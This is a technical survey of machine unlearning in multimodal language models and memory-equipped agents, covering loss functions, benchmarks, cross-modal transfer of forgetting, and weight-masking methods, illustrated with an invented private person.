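# Unlearning in multimodal language models and LLM-based agents

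## Unlearning, and where a model or agent can hold a fact

Machine unlearning tries to make a trained model behave as if it had never learned certain information. Early work dealt with classifiers, which sort inputs into a fixed set of labels. Most current work deals with large language models, which can repeat passages and personal details from their training text. Many of these models now also take images, and many run as agents, which are programs that call a language model in a loop and give it a lasting memory, tools such as web search, or both. Such a system can hold a piece of information in several places, but most unlearning methods change only the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts).

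European law prompted much of the research on unlearning. Article 17 of the General Data Protection Regulation, which has applied since 2018, gives people a right, with exceptions, to make companies erase their personal data. Researchers commonly take the article to cover models trained on that data as well, though this reading is still open to dispute (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024, *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*). A model is trained on data from thousands of people or more, so deleting the whole model at one person's request would be extreme, and researchers looked for a way to remove a single person's contribution. Copyright holders have a similar interest, and several newspapers have sued OpenAI and Microsoft over the use of their articles (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026, *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*). Developers also want to make models safer by removing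 knowledge that helps someone build a weapon while keeping the rest of biology and chemistry.

A privacy request usually specifies particular records, whereas a dangerous ability may not come from any particular record. Bogen and colleagues therefore separate *removal*, after which the data has no influence on the weights, from *suppression*, after which the content stops appearing in the output. Neither guarantees the other. An output filter can hide a phone number that the weights still encode, and a model retrained without a certain phone number can still produce it, because it has learned what phone numbers look like. *Position* (2026) argues that researchers overuse the word "unlearning" and should keep it for methods judged against retraining, calling the rest suppression, safety alignment or policy control. By that standard, much of the literature misuses the term, but it remains in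 common use.

### The never-exposed reference

In an invented example, a model's training data includes a captioned photograph revealing that Ruth Pellow, a private person, lives in the town of Skerrow. Within the full training set $D$, the *forget set* $D_f$ is the part to remove, here the photograph and its caption, and the *retain set* $D_r$ is everything else. More loosely, "retain set" also means the knowledge and abilities that the model must keep.

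Training involves chance, such as the order of the examples, so a training algorithm $A$ run on $D$ gives a distribution over possible models. *Exact unlearning* is a procedure $U$ whose results have the same distribution as models that never had the forget set:

$$U(A(D), D_f) \sim A(D_r)$$

Retraining from scratch on $D_r$ meets this definition, but it is usually too expensive for a large model. Some training schemes reduce how much of the model needs retraining, but a developer can't add them to an existing model. *Approximate unlearning* starts from the trained weights and adjusts them until the model resembles a retrained one. In a few settings, proofs bound the remaining difference. For language models, the evidence comes mostly from a set of test questions, and Xu and colleagues stress that agreement on a finite set of questions falls well short of the exact definition.

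The retrained model is the usual *never-exposed reference*, a system built in the same way but without the target information. The goal is to match this reference's behavior, not to make the model silent on the topic. If asked where Ruth Pellow lives, a never-exposed model might say it doesn't know or name a plausible town, and occasionally it would guess correctly. A model that refuses every question about her, or gives the correct answer, "Skerrow", a far lower probability than the reference would, reveals that there was something to remove.

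Agents need a separate reference, because a conversation that takes place after release was never in $D$. *AfterDeleteBench* (Saleh, Nahavandi and colleagues, 2026) uses pairs of agents. One agent receives a secret in conversation, and the record of it is later deleted. Its twin receives a neutral message at the same point, and everything else matches. If the exposed agent reveals the secret more often than its twin, the exposure explains the difference.

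Deciding what belongs in the forget set is hard even when unlearning only targets a model's weights. A model may have learned one fact from many documents, and Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *RWKU*, compare finding them all to searching for a needle in a haystack. If a club newsletter in the training data also places Ruth Pellow in Skerrow, retraining without the photograph satisfies the definition of exact unlearning, but the model still learns the town from the newsletter.

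### Four loss functions

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token, which is a word or piece of a word. Training lowers the loss $L(S,w)$, the average negative log-probability that a model with weights $w$ assigns to the correct answer tokens in a set $S$ of questions with answers. Four ways of reversing this training for a forget set $F$, with a retain set $R$, recur across the literature. The first three follow *TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024).

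*Gradient ascent* (GA) minimises

$$-L(F,w)$$

It pushes down the probability of "Skerrow" and goes on pushing after the answer has gone, so the replies can end in gibberish.

*Gradient difference* (GD) adds ordinary training on retained examples:

$$-L(F,w) + L(R,w)$$

The push against "Skerrow" is the same, while answers about other people get steady reinforcement.

*KL minimisation* (KL) ties the model to its former self instead of to the correct answers:

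$$-L(F,w) + \frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{s \in R}\frac{1}{|s|}\sum_{i}\mathrm{KL}\big(M_0(s_{<i})\,\|\,M_w(s_{<i})\big)$$

Here $M_0$ is the original model, $M_w$ is the current one, and the Kullback–Leibler divergence KL measures how much their next-token predictions differ. Training makes "Skerrow" less likely. On retained text, the model should still predict what the original model did, including its mistakes.

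*Negative preference optimisation* (NPO) comes from Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*. They adapted a method that trains models on pairs of better and worse answers and kept only the worse half:

$$\frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{F}\left[\log\left(1+r^{\beta}\right)\right], \qquad r=\frac{\pi_w(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)}$$

NPO also makes "Skerrow" less likely, but its push weakens as the answer's probability falls. The ratio $r$ is the answer's current probability divided by its original one. Differentiating the loss shows that each example gets the gradient-ascent push multiplied by $2r^{\beta}/(1+r^{\beta})$, which is 1 at the start, when $r=1$, and shrinks towards 0 as $r$ does. *MUSE* (Lee, Huang and colleagues, 2024) uses $\beta = 0.1$. At that value, an answer a thousand times less likely than before still gets about two thirds of the full push, and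 one $10^{30}$ times less likely gets about a five-hundredth. Long answers can fall that far because their token probabilities multiply. As $\beta$ approaches zero, the weakening disappears and NPO becomes gradient ascent.

None of the four losses specifies what the model should produce in place of the lost answer. The model may name another town or write an incoherent sentence. Maini and colleagues show a reply from a model trained with KL minimisation that degenerates into "running running running". They also tried training on answers such as "I do not know" for the forget set, which replaces the fact with a refusal.

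### Text benchmarks and common measures

Maini and colleagues built TOFU to fully control what a model knows. The dataset contains 200 fictitious authors with 20 question-and-answer pairs each, all written by GPT-4. The experimenter fine-tunes a model on all 4,000 pairs, then applies an unlearning method to remove 2, 10 or 20 authors. Because the authors exist nowhere else, fine-tuning a second copy of the original model on only the retained authors produces, with little compute, a reference model that was never trained on the forgotten ones. To measure forgetting, TOFU calculates how probable false answers are under each model relative to a paraphrase of the true answer, then tests whether the two models' ratios could come from the same distribution.

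RWKU is more realistic but less controlled. Its targets are 200 famous people whom existing models already know, with 13,131 probes of the target knowledge and 11,379 of neighbouring facts. Some of the forget probes use tricks such as role play to elicit the answer. Jin and colleagues supply only the person's name and the model, with no forget set or retain set to train on. There is also no version of the model trained without data about a target such as Stephen King to compare against.

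MUSE tests unlearning on long real texts: BBC news articles and the Harry Potter novels. Lee and colleagues set six criteria. Three serve the owner of the data: the model should not repeat the text, answer questions about it, or reveal that it was in the training data. The other three serve the company that runs the model: the model should keep its general abilities, and the unlearning method should handle large removals and successive requests. For the novels, the retain set consists of fan-wiki pages, so a method has to remove the books from the model while preserving what it learned from encyclopaedia-style pages about them.

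Scoring free-form answers usually means counting the words they share with a reference answer. *Can Agents Truly Forget?* (Lin, Xu and colleagues, 2026) defines *token F1* as twice the number of shared words, divided by the total number of words in both answers. *ROUGE-L recall* is the length of the longest sequence of words that appears in both answers in the same order, gaps allowed, divided by the length of the reference answer. Both metrics take little compute, but they can mislead. If the reference answer is "Ruth Pellow lives in Skerrow", the reply "She lives in Skerrow" reveals the secret but scores 0.67 on token F1 and 0.6 on ROUGE-L recall, while the wrong answer "Ruth Pellow lives in Camborne" scores 0.8 on both.

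*Membership inference* asks whether a particular record was in the training data, whatever the model answers about it. The basic attack looks at the loss, since a model tends to find text it has trained on unusually easy to predict. A common score for such attacks is the AUC, the chance that the attack ranks a random training record above a random outside one, so that 0.5 means guessing. MUSE's privacy measure sets the unlearned model's AUC against that of a retrained model:

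$$\mathrm{PrivLeak} = \frac{\mathrm{AUC}_{\text{unlearned}}-\mathrm{AUC}_{\text{retrained}}}{\mathrm{AUC}_{\text{retrained}}}$$

Unlearning has failed if the value is far from zero in either direction. The record will be suspiciously easy to predict if the model unlearned too little, or suspiciously hard if it unlearned too much.

### The parts of a multimodal model

A multimodal model, in the sense that matters here, is a language model with a way of taking in pictures. An image $x$ first enters a *vision encoder* $E$, a network pre-trained on images, which returns one vector for each of $n$ patches of the picture. A small *connecting layer* $P$, often called a projector, converts each of those vectors to the format that the language model uses for its own tokens. The language model $f$ then processes the converted patches and the question $q$ as a single sequence and writes its answer:

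$$\text{answer} = f\big([\,P(E(x))\,;\,\mathrm{emb}(q)\,]\big)$$

where $\mathrm{emb}(q)$ is the question in token form. *Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023), which describes the model LLaVA, used a single matrix as the connecting layer. *LLaVA-OneVision-1.5* (2025) keeps the three parts and uses a small neural network in that place. In *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales* (2026) the connecting layer is the only part that trains, while the encoder and the language model stay fixed. With that recipe, a fact that the language model picked up from text can become reachable from a photograph without any change to the weights that hold it.

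Answering "Where does the woman in this picture live?" takes visual recognition to identify Ruth Pellow from her face and fact recall to retrieve that she lives in Skerrow. *MMUNLEARNER* (Huo, Yan and colleagues, 2025) treats learned visual patterns and textual facts as separate kinds of knowledge. A model that has lost only the ability to recognise her face will fail on the picture question but still answer the typed question "Where does Ruth Pellow live?"

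### The parts of an agent

Lin and colleagues describe an agent as a language model $f_\theta$, a persistent memory $\mathcal{M}$, a set of tools $\mathcal{T}$, and a policy $\pi$ that governs when the agent answers, reads or writes memory, or calls a tool. In practice, the policy lies partly in the model's weights and partly in the instructions and code around the model.

Memory is the least familiar of these, and it is more than a log of conversations because the model adds text of its own. *Forget the Lineage* (Ameur, Mokhtari and Bouzefrane, 2026) describes the usual cycle. When a message arrives, the memory software searches for related memories by comparing embeddings, vectors that represent the meaning of a text, and puts what it finds into the model's prompt along with the message. The model then writes new memories, such as extracted facts, corrections to older facts or a summary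 of the session, and the software stores an embedding of each. These memories enter later prompts, from which the model writes further memories. In one of the paper's runs, the model wrote 967 memories from 2,795 turns of conversation.

### One home town in five places

Suppose that Skerrow has got into an agent by every available path.

Training on the captioned photograph adjusts many shared weights but doesn't store a copy of the file in the model. Traces of the photograph may be in the vision encoder, the connecting layer or the language model. GA, GD, KL and NPO were designed to unlearn information held in the weights.

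A neighbour later tells the agent, "Ruth Pellow has moved back to Skerrow, remind me to send a card." The software saves the message as a chat record, a database entry that anyone with access can find and delete. Saving it doesn't change the model's weights, so there is no weight change to undo by training with a loss function.

That evening the agent writes a summary of the day, which mentions a card for Ruth Pellow in Skerrow, and a week later it uses the summary to update the neighbour's profile. The summary and the profile entry are *derived records*. Ameur and colleagues describe a similar case in which a user asks an agent to forget a message with a door code, but the code survives in an extracted fact, a summary, a profile entry and possibly last night's backup. Finding all of these requires *provenance*, a record of which stored items went into which others. The survey *Always-On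 Agents* (2026) calls a deletion that misses the derived copies "only a retrieval edit". *Privacy Protection in Self-Evolving Personal Agents* (Lin, Wang and Zhang, 2026) shows that private facts can also spread beyond memory, into the standing instructions that agents revise for themselves and the reusable skills they save.

The agent can also search a document index that includes a village newsletter with Ruth Pellow's address. Indexing software cuts the file into passages and stores an embedding of each. When a question comes in, the closest passages go into the prompt. The address now exists in the file, in a passage, in an embedding, and perhaps in a cache of recent answers.

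Last, a local newspaper's website mentions her at the Skerrow flower show. The agent doesn't hold this fact until it runs a search. Its operator can block the query or filter the result but can't delete the newspaper's page. Xu and colleagues make the same distinction between everything a removal request covers and the part the operator can change and inspect.

Suppose *parametric unlearning*, which works by changing weights, succeeds completely, so that the model is indistinguishable from one retrained without the photograph. When someone asks where Ruth Pellow lives, the memory search returns the evening summary, the software places it in the prompt, and the model still answers "Skerrow". The retrained model would do the same, because unlearning is supposed to preserve the ability to answer from text in the prompt. Parametric unlearning has dealt with only one of the five places that hold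 the fact.

A developer could train the model never to write "Skerrow" next to her name, even with the summary in the prompt. That would be suppression, and it would make the model misreport a document it was given. Clearing the memory instead would leave the weights, the index and the web page unchanged. Information can also move between these places. If the agent finds the newspaper page and saves the conversation, its memory will hold the town again, in a new record that the earlier deletion didn't cover. This return of information from one part of an agent to another is called *backflow*, and it can start from the weights or the web.

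## What it means to forget a fact tied to an image

To answer a question about a photographed person, a model must recognize the person and recall the relevant fact. If either step fails, the model fails to answer correctly, and its reply often doesn't show which step was at fault.

A little arithmetic makes the problem concrete. Let $a$ be the probability that the model recognises a person from a picture, and $b$ the probability that it recalls a given fact once it knows who the person is. Leaving out lucky guesses,

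$$P(\text{correct} \mid \text{picture}) = ab, \qquad P(\text{correct} \mid \text{typed name}) = b$$

With $a = b = 0.9$, the model answers 81% of picture questions correctly. An unlearning method could cut that to about 20% by lowering $a$ to 0.22, so that the model no longer recognizes most of the faces, or by lowering $b$ to 0.22, so that it loses most of the facts. Although the two resulting models score the same on picture questions, the one that lost the faces still answers 90% of typed questions correctly, while the one that lost the facts answers only 22%.

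Real models may not keep the steps this separate. A model fine-tuned on the statement "The woman in this picture lives in Skerrow" might learn to link her face directly to the town, without retrieving her name. Asking the model to name the person in the picture helps show what it has lost.

In one example from *PPU-Bench*, Guang, Zhan and colleagues (2026) showed a model a picture of Marlon Brando and asked what the person shown had supported in 1963 regarding civil rights. The correct answer was that he took part in the March on Washington. After unlearning with three of the six methods they tried, the model still recognized Brando and named him, but it no longer recalled the fact and denied that he had publicly taken such a position. Guang and colleagues count these replies as safe because they don't reveal the target fact, though the replies are also false statements about a real person.

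### Four targets for one request

Researchers have aimed for at least four different results, and each would suit a different request from Ruth Pellow.

Huo and colleagues want the model to forget what a person looks like and nothing else. After unlearning, it should fail to identify Ruth Pellow in a photograph, but still describe her coat and the street behind her and answer typed questions about her. The matching never-exposed reference is a model trained on the same text but never on pictures of her. This target suits someone who objects to face recognition, for instance because a stranger could photograph her on a bus and learn her name. It wouldn't keep her address private, since anyone who knows her name can still ask the model for it.

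Removing the whole person means that the model outputs no information about her when given either her face or her name. Guang and colleagues call this *complete unlearning*. It is the natural reading of an erasure request from a private person who appears in the training data by accident. For a politician, it would remove public history along with private details.

Guang and colleagues argue that people rarely want a model to forget them entirely and usually want it to forget particular details, though they cite no data on actual requests. In their *selective* setting, the model must forget the sensitive facts about every person and keep the rest. In their *personalised* setting, each person has a separate list of facts to remove. In both settings, the model should still recognise the face so that it can answer other questions about the same picture.

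The last target is a false claim. Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2025) built *OFFSIDE* around football transfer rumours, including "visual rumours", in which the claim appears in the image itself. The subject of such a rumour would want the model to forget the claim but keep the true facts about his career. This is hard to test because a model that can read text in images will repeat a printed claim when shown the image, even if the claim was never in its training data. This may partly explain why every method Zheng and colleagues tried did poorly on visual rumours.

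Suppose the model has also learned that Ruth Pellow is a piano teacher. In the last two rows, it has instead learned from a doctored poster in its training data that she lives in Camborne. The tests in those rows use an ordinary photograph of her. "Doesn't know" stands for whatever the never-exposed reference would reply.

| | Photo: where does she live? | Name: where does she live? | Photo: what is her job? | Name: what is her job? |
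|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | Skerrow | Skerrow | Piano teacher | Piano teacher |
| After removing the visual pattern | Doesn't know | Skerrow | Doesn't know | Piano teacher |
| After removing the whole person | Doesn't know | Doesn't know | Doesn't know | Doesn't know |
| After removing the home town only | Doesn't know | Doesn't know | Piano teacher | Piano teacher |
| Before unlearning, with the false poster | Camborne | Camborne | Piano teacher | Piano teacher |
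| After removing the falsehood | Skerrow | Skerrow | Piano teacher | Piano teacher |

The photo question about her home has the same correct result under the first three targets, so a benchmark needs the other columns to show which of these targets a method has reached. The final row applies only if the model learned the true town from another source. Otherwise, the model should answer that it doesn't know.

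### Planted facts and facts the model already knows

Most benchmarks for multimodal unlearning first teach a model new facts and then test whether a method can remove them. *CLEAR* (Dontsov, Korzh and colleagues, 2024) adds faces to the 200 fictitious authors in the text benchmark TOFU. The researchers generated 2,000 faces with an image model and matched one to each author by age, gender and ethnicity. They made many of the faces older because the authors tended to be old. A second image model then produced scenes with each author, based on TOFU's questions and answers. From every eight candidate images, the researchers kept the one that a set of fake-image detectors rated most realistic. *CLEAR* contains 3,770 of these images with captions, alongside TOFU's text questions. Separate tests with celebrity faces and everyday pictures check that the model keeps its general visual abilities.

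*MLLMU-Bench*, by Liu, Dou and colleagues (2025), has 500 fictitious profiles and 153 profiles of real celebrities. Each fictitious profile comes with a portrait and 14 multiple-choice questions. According to Huo and colleagues, seven of the questions are about the portrait and seven use text alone. The experimenter fine-tunes a model on the fictitious people, unlearns some of them, and then uses the celebrities, whom the model already knew, to check whether the procedure damaged other knowledge.

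OFFSIDE also plants the information to be forgotten by first fine-tuning the model on rumours about real footballers. It covers 80 players with about 15,700 questions, and it can test the removal of either selected information about a player or everything about them.

Guang and colleagues wanted to avoid planting facts through fine-tuning, because facts learned in a short round of fine-tuning may be stored in the weights differently from facts that appeared many times in pre-training. They took 500 public figures from a ranking of famous people and had a language model sort the facts in their Wikipedia biographies into basic, ordinary and sensitive. Stephen King's birthplace is basic, his novels are ordinary, and the 1999 accident in which a van hit him is sensitive. The language model wrote text questions from these facts, and a picture version of each question replaced the name with a phrase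 such as "the person in the image". The researchers then dropped questions that the model Qwen3-VL-8B answered poorly, which left 12,167 picture questions and the same number of text questions.

For the personalised setting, Guang and colleagues asked three language models to play each public figure and choose which facts to delete. A fact went on the list if at least two models chose it, and people checked the results. Given 24 facts about Jimi Hendrix, the three models selected nine, seven and six for deletion. The lists are a reasonable way to make the task hard, but they are guesses about what people would want deleted, as Guang and colleagues acknowledge.

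PPU-Bench uses real public figures, so unlike CLEAR, it has no reference model that was never exposed to the facts being forgotten. A low score therefore shows that the model has stopped giving an answer, but not that it behaves like a model that never learned the fact.

### From text to pictures and back

A removal request may identify a person by name, but a later user may ask about that person using only a photograph. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Does Forgetting Transfer Across Modalities?*, tested whether forgetting carries over from names to pictures and from pictures to names. Their benchmark, UNLINK-VL, covers 250 real people, landmarks, films, games and other things that two families of models could identify by name and from each of two pictures. They used one picture for unlearning and the other for testing, so that a model couldn't pass by reacting only to an image it had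 seen during unlearning.

Each fact has two matching questions, such as "What is Taylor Swift's place of birth?" and the same question about "the person in the image". The training passages also come in two versions, one with the name and one with a picture and a phrase such as "the person in the picture". Liu and colleagues ran four methods on each version. Gradient ascent and NPO make the model less likely to produce the correct passage. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the model to prefer a passage with false facts, and refusal training teaches it to say that it doesn't know. They ran each method once on all the weights and once with LoRA, which trains only a small set of added weights.

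Before unlearning, Qwen3-VL-8B answered 85.1% of the typed questions and 82.6% of the picture questions about the targets. Averaging the eight runs in each direction gives these relative falls in accuracy:

| | Typed questions | Picture questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unlearning with text only | 30% | 9% |
| Unlearning with pictures | 19% | 31% |

Text-only unlearning had less than a third of its effect when the question came with a picture. When the unlearning used pictures, about three fifths of its effect carried over to typed questions. NPO on all the weights caused the most forgetting. Using text, it cut accuracy to 49.8% on typed questions but only to 71.0% on questions with pictures. Using pictures, it cut accuracy to 45.2% on questions with pictures and 62.9% on typed questions. In one example, after text-only gradient ascent on all the weights, the model answered that it wasn't sure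 where Taylor Swift was born. When shown her picture, it answered "Reading, Pennsylvania", very close to the right answer, West Reading. Liu and colleagues found the same asymmetry in a model four times the size.

They conclude that multimodal unlearning "remains effective" under typed questions. That overstates the result, since between 63% and 75% of the typed answers were still correct after unlearning. Even on picture questions, the forgetting was fragile. Rewording these questions lowered accuracy by about three points before unlearning, but raised it from 45.2% to 53.8% after picture-trained NPO on all the weights.

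Some of the apparent transfer is also general damage to the model. Liu and colleagues tested 500 related people and things that the model was supposed to keep, and accuracy on those fell as well. After text-only gradient ascent on all the weights, picture accuracy fell by 8.4 points for the targets and by 17.0 points for these retained neighbours. Subtracting the neighbours' loss from the targets' loss is a crude correction, since some of the neighbours' loss may come from their closeness to the targets, but it changes the results a good deal. From text to pictures, no run shows more than 2.6 points of forgetting after the subtraction, and in half of the runs the neighbours lost more accuracy than the targets. From pictures to text, DPO, NPO and refusal training still show between 7 and 11 points, while gradient ascent shows 3 or fewer. By this measure, text-only training caused almost no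 targeted forgetting on picture questions, but picture training did cause some on text questions.

Zheng and colleagues found the same weakness in OFFSIDE, where methods that erased only text-based knowledge failed on planted rumours tied to images. *Cross-Modal Unlearning via Influential Neuron Path Editing in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) describes inconsistent forgetting across modalities in methods that edit individual neurons, so the problem isn't limited to the usual loss functions. In *UMU-Bench*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) argue that researchers have mostly reused single-modality techniques without checking that the knowledge is removed from both modalities. Their benchmark has 653 profiles for checking this.

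Transfer may be poor because text-only training teaches the model to withhold "West Reading" after the words "Taylor Swift", which a picture question doesn't contain. If the model gets from the image patches to the birthplace through partly different computations, the training may leave the parts that differ mostly unchanged.

### Losing the face and keeping the facts

Guang and colleagues studied the opposite direction, from pictures to text, and their main result seems less encouraging. The table shows Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy on multiple-choice questions about the forgotten facts, before and after unlearning with gradient difference, which adds ordinary training on retained examples. The complete setting removes 30% of the people.

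| Setting | Picture questions | Typed questions |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 60.4% → 14.0% | 60.0% → 62.3% |
| Selective | 65.3% → 34.8% | 60.2% → 31.2% |
| Personalised | 62.5% → 58.9% | 57.5% → 52.7% |

In the complete setting, the model lost most of its accuracy on questions asked with a picture but none on typed questions. Guang and colleagues conclude that the model had suppressed the person's visual identity and left the facts in place. A second model, Gemma3-12B, showed the same pattern, with picture accuracy falling from 62.7% to 10.7% and typed accuracy staying at about 63%. This is a failure if the request was to remove the whole person, but close to a success under Huo and colleagues' definition, since the model no longer connects the face to the facts and still answers typed questions about those facts.

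This happens because the complete setting puts every fact about some people in the forget set and every fact about the others in the retain set. If the training examples all have pictures, the model can satisfy the loss by failing to recognise certain faces, without changing what it knows about anyone. The selective setting removes that shortcut. For example, it puts Stephen King's accident in the forget set and his novels in the retain set, both with his face. A model that stops recognising him will get the questions about his novels wrong, so it has to change how it handles the facts. Accuracy on the forget set then falls for both picture and typed questions, while accuracy on the retained facts rises slightly.

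Plain gradient ascent partly tests this explanation, because it never trains on retained examples and so nothing in its training preserves recognition of the face. In the selective setting, it lowered multiple-choice accuracy from 65.3% to 51.7% on questions with pictures and left accuracy on typed questions at about 60%. These results are consistent with the explanation, although the model's free-text answers to typed questions got worse.

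Even the faces that seemed forgotten were not entirely forgotten. When Guang and colleagues replaced the forgotten pictures with other photographs of the same people, forgetting weakened most in the complete setting. For Gemma3-12B after gradient difference, the overlap between the model's replies and the correct answers rose to about three and a half times its earlier level. The model had evidently learned, in part, to fail on particular photographs.

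The personalised results are harder to explain, because gradient difference removed almost nothing even though the same person again has both facts to forget and facts to keep. A likely reason is that sensitive facts resemble one another, so a model in the selective setting can learn to avoid topics such as illness or arrests. A personalised list may delete one family detail and keep another, so the model has no such pattern to learn. NPO forgot more in this setting, with picture accuracy down to 40.8%, but accuracy on typed questions about retained facts fell from 63.1% to 43.1%.

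### Whether the findings conflict

Liu and colleagues report that unlearning from pictures carries over to text, while Guang and colleagues report that it often leaves text answers unchanged. Much of this disagreement disappears when their designs are compared. Liu and colleagues test both directions and find that unlearning transfers better from pictures to text than from text to pictures. Guang and colleagues report unlearning only on examples that include pictures, so their results can't contradict that ranking. Both groups also find that a model trained on pictures to forget a whole person or thing keeps most of its text answers.

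They still differ on how much typed accuracy falls. It dropped by 12% to 26% of its original value in Liu and colleagues' runs, but didn't drop at all under gradient difference in PPU-Bench's complete setting. The retained examples probably explain much of this difference. Gradient difference also trains on other people's pictures and facts, which protects the model's general recall and encourages it to use the face to separate what to forget from what to keep. The four methods in UNLINK-VL train only on passages and refusals about the targets, so nothing in their training directly repairs damage that spreads to text.

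NPO gives some support for this, because Guang and colleagues also ran it without retained examples. In the complete setting, the overlap score for its typed answers fell from 0.75 to 0.61 for forgotten people and about as much, from 0.76 to 0.63, for retained people. The lack of retained examples can't be the full explanation, since several of Liu and colleagues' runs hurt the targets clearly more than their neighbours. The studies also differ in their kinds of target, their training passages and the form of their test questions. Running UNLINK-VL with retained examples would show how much of its transfer to text remains.

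Huo and colleagues seem to contradict both groups. Using planted facts, they trained on picture questions only and concluded that standard methods remove textual knowledge but do not easily erase visual concepts. On MLLMU-Bench with the model LLaVA-1.5-7B, gradient ascent lowered accuracy on the forgotten people by 2.6 points for picture questions and 5.9 for text questions. But it also lowered text accuracy on the retained people by 5.3 points. The other three standard methods lowered text accuracy slightly more for the retained people than for the forgotten ones. These losses look like general damage to the model's text answers and give little evidence that it forgot anyone in particular.

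In a second model, Qwen2-VL-7B, training on pictures did remove some targeted facts from text. Gradient ascent lowered typed accuracy by 8.3 points for forgotten people and only 1.0 point for retained people. KL minimisation had a similar but weaker effect. Gradient difference and NPO again lowered accuracy slightly more for retained people than for forgotten people. Planted facts may make transfer from pictures to text easier, since the model learned the face and the biography together in one short round of fine-tuning, but these experiments don't test that.

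If a request covers the whole person, the obvious response is to train on both kinds of question, and Dontsov and colleagues found that unlearning text and images jointly worked better than unlearning either alone. The results also depended heavily on the method. On their measure of what a model knows about the forgotten authors, the original model scored 0.35 and a reference model never exposed to them scored 0.19. Gradient ascent, gradient difference and KL minimisation all reduced the score to zero, but they also scored zero on the retained authors. A version of DPO that trains the model to prefer "I don't know" came closest to the reference, at 0.22, and its score on the retained authors fell only from 0.51 to 0.48.

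## Methods for removing visual knowledge from the weights

Researchers developed gradient ascent, gradient difference and NPO for text models. On questions about pictures, these losses often removed too little of the targeted knowledge or damaged the model's answers about other people. Methods designed for multimodal models differ in which part of the model they change, what signal they train it on, and how they protect its general understanding of images.

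### Where to change the model

An image passes through the vision encoder, then the connecting layer, then the language model, and training can change any of the three. Changing the encoder can stop it from producing features that distinguish Ruth Pellow's face from others, without affecting answers to typed questions about her, which don't pass through the encoder. But every other image does, so the change may affect how the model processes those too. Changing the language model can alter the stored facts themselves, but may also damage its answers to typed questions.

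Wang, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *Robust MLLM Unlearning via Visual Knowledge Distillation*, argue for changing only the visual parts of the model. They cite interpretability studies in which the encoder and connecting layer mostly handled recognition and the language model supplied the facts. *One Modality to Forget Them All* (2026) reaches the opposite conclusion about harmful content. When training on pictures changed only the encoder, or only the layer that joins images to text, the model's answers to harmful typed questions stayed as unsafe as before. Changing the language model did make those answers safer. The two findings are compatible because removing a dangerous recipe requires changing the model's answers to typed questions, while forgetting only a face requires leaving them unchanged.

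The connecting layer also affects how far the change carries over. Unlearning from pictures spread well to text in InstructBLIP, which compresses every image into 32 vectors before passing it to the language model. LLaVA passes the image patches to its language model alongside the text, and *One Modality to Forget Them All* suggests that the language model learns to process the two separately. This may partly explain why forgetting transfers so poorly between names and pictures.

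The training signal can come from a picture, from text that describes it, or from both. *Words Before Pixels* (2026) reports that mixtures including text often worked better than pictures alone or pictures paired with text throughout. But text can't always replace the picture, because a caption may leave out the detail that matters, and training on text alone can weaken the link between the model's words and what an image shows.

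Preserving a model's other abilities is harder when unlearning images than when unlearning facts. A developer can train on retained examples, freeze some of the weights, or penalise divergence from the original model. But training on a few hundred retained portraits does little to preserve the model's ability to interpret street signs or X-rays, and a method can pass a test on retained faces while damaging the model's vision in general.

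### A new name for an old face

In *Single Image Unlearning*, Li, Wei and colleagues (2024) made an early attempt to remove a person's face from a multimodal model using one photograph. To see how a model responds to a face it has never seen, they first showed LLaVA 190 private photographs that couldn't have been in its training data. It gave vague or wrong answers such as "man", "woman" or "John".

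From a single picture of Donald Trump, they then wrote four kinds of training example. One gives the man in the picture an invented name, such as Jacob Campbell. Another gives Trump an invented appearance, because otherwise the model attached both names to the same face. A third repeats a true fact about Trump so that the model keeps it, and the last kind covers unrelated subjects. The loss for a training set $S$ is

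$$0.9\,L(S,w) + 0.75\sum_{t} k_t \sum_{v} k_v\, p_0(v)\log\frac{p_0(v)}{p_w(v)}$$

The first term is ordinary training on the examples. The second keeps the current model's prediction $p_w$ for each next token $v$ close to the original prediction $p_0$. Without the switches $k_t$ and $k_v$, the second term would pull the model back towards saying "Donald Trump", so $k_t$ is 0 at positions where the invented name appears and $k_v$ is 0 for the tokens of the real name. Each is 1 otherwise.

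Training took six steps on four A100 GPUs. On pictures of Trump that weren't used in training, the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA failed to name him 99% of the time, and the 13-billion-parameter version 90%. The smaller model averaged 60.7 on eight general image benchmarks, compared with 9.0 after gradient ascent, which made it output mostly blanks and repeated tokens.

When shown a family photograph, the unlearned model misnamed Trump, as intended, but it also misnamed his wife Melania, whom it still recognised when she was pictured alone. Li and colleagues call this a "positive butterfly effect" and suggest that the model, no longer recognising Trump, inferred that the woman beside him couldn't be his wife. Misnaming her is still an error, and the invented name is a more specific falsehood than the model's vague replies to the 190 photographs.

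### A mask over the weights

Huo and colleagues use MMUnlearner to remove a person's face from a model while keeping the facts about that person. The method is gradient difference with a mask that determines which weights unlearning can change.

The first step divides the data. A target set $T$ holds the picture questions about the people to forget. A protected set $P$ holds typed questions about those same people, along with picture and typed questions about everyone else. The second step measures how much each weight $w_j$ matters to each set, using the squared gradient of the loss in the original model $w_0$:

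$$s_j(D) = \left(\frac{\partial L(D,w_0)}{\partial w_j}\right)^2$$

A large value means that a small change to the weight would noticeably change the answers. This is a common approximation to the diagonal of the Fisher information matrix, a statistical measure of how sensitive a model's predictions are to its parameters. The third step compares the two values:

$$m_j = \begin{cases}1 & \text{if } s_j(T)/s_j(P) \ge 1\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

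Last comes the training. With learning rate $\eta$, forget set $F$ and retain set $R$, both made of picture questions, each weight moves by

$$\Delta w_j = \eta\left(m_j\,\frac{\partial L(F,w)}{\partial w_j} - \frac{\partial L(R,w)}{\partial w_j}\right)$$

The mask applies only to the forgetting, so training on retained examples can still adjust every weight.

This example illustrates the method with five invented weights and a learning rate of 0.1. For simplicity, it uses the same retain gradient for both the mask and the update.

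| Weight | Forget gradient | Retain gradient | Ratio of squares | Mask | Change with mask | Change without mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 16 | 1 | +0.06 | +0.06 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.44 | 0 | −0.09 | −0.03 |
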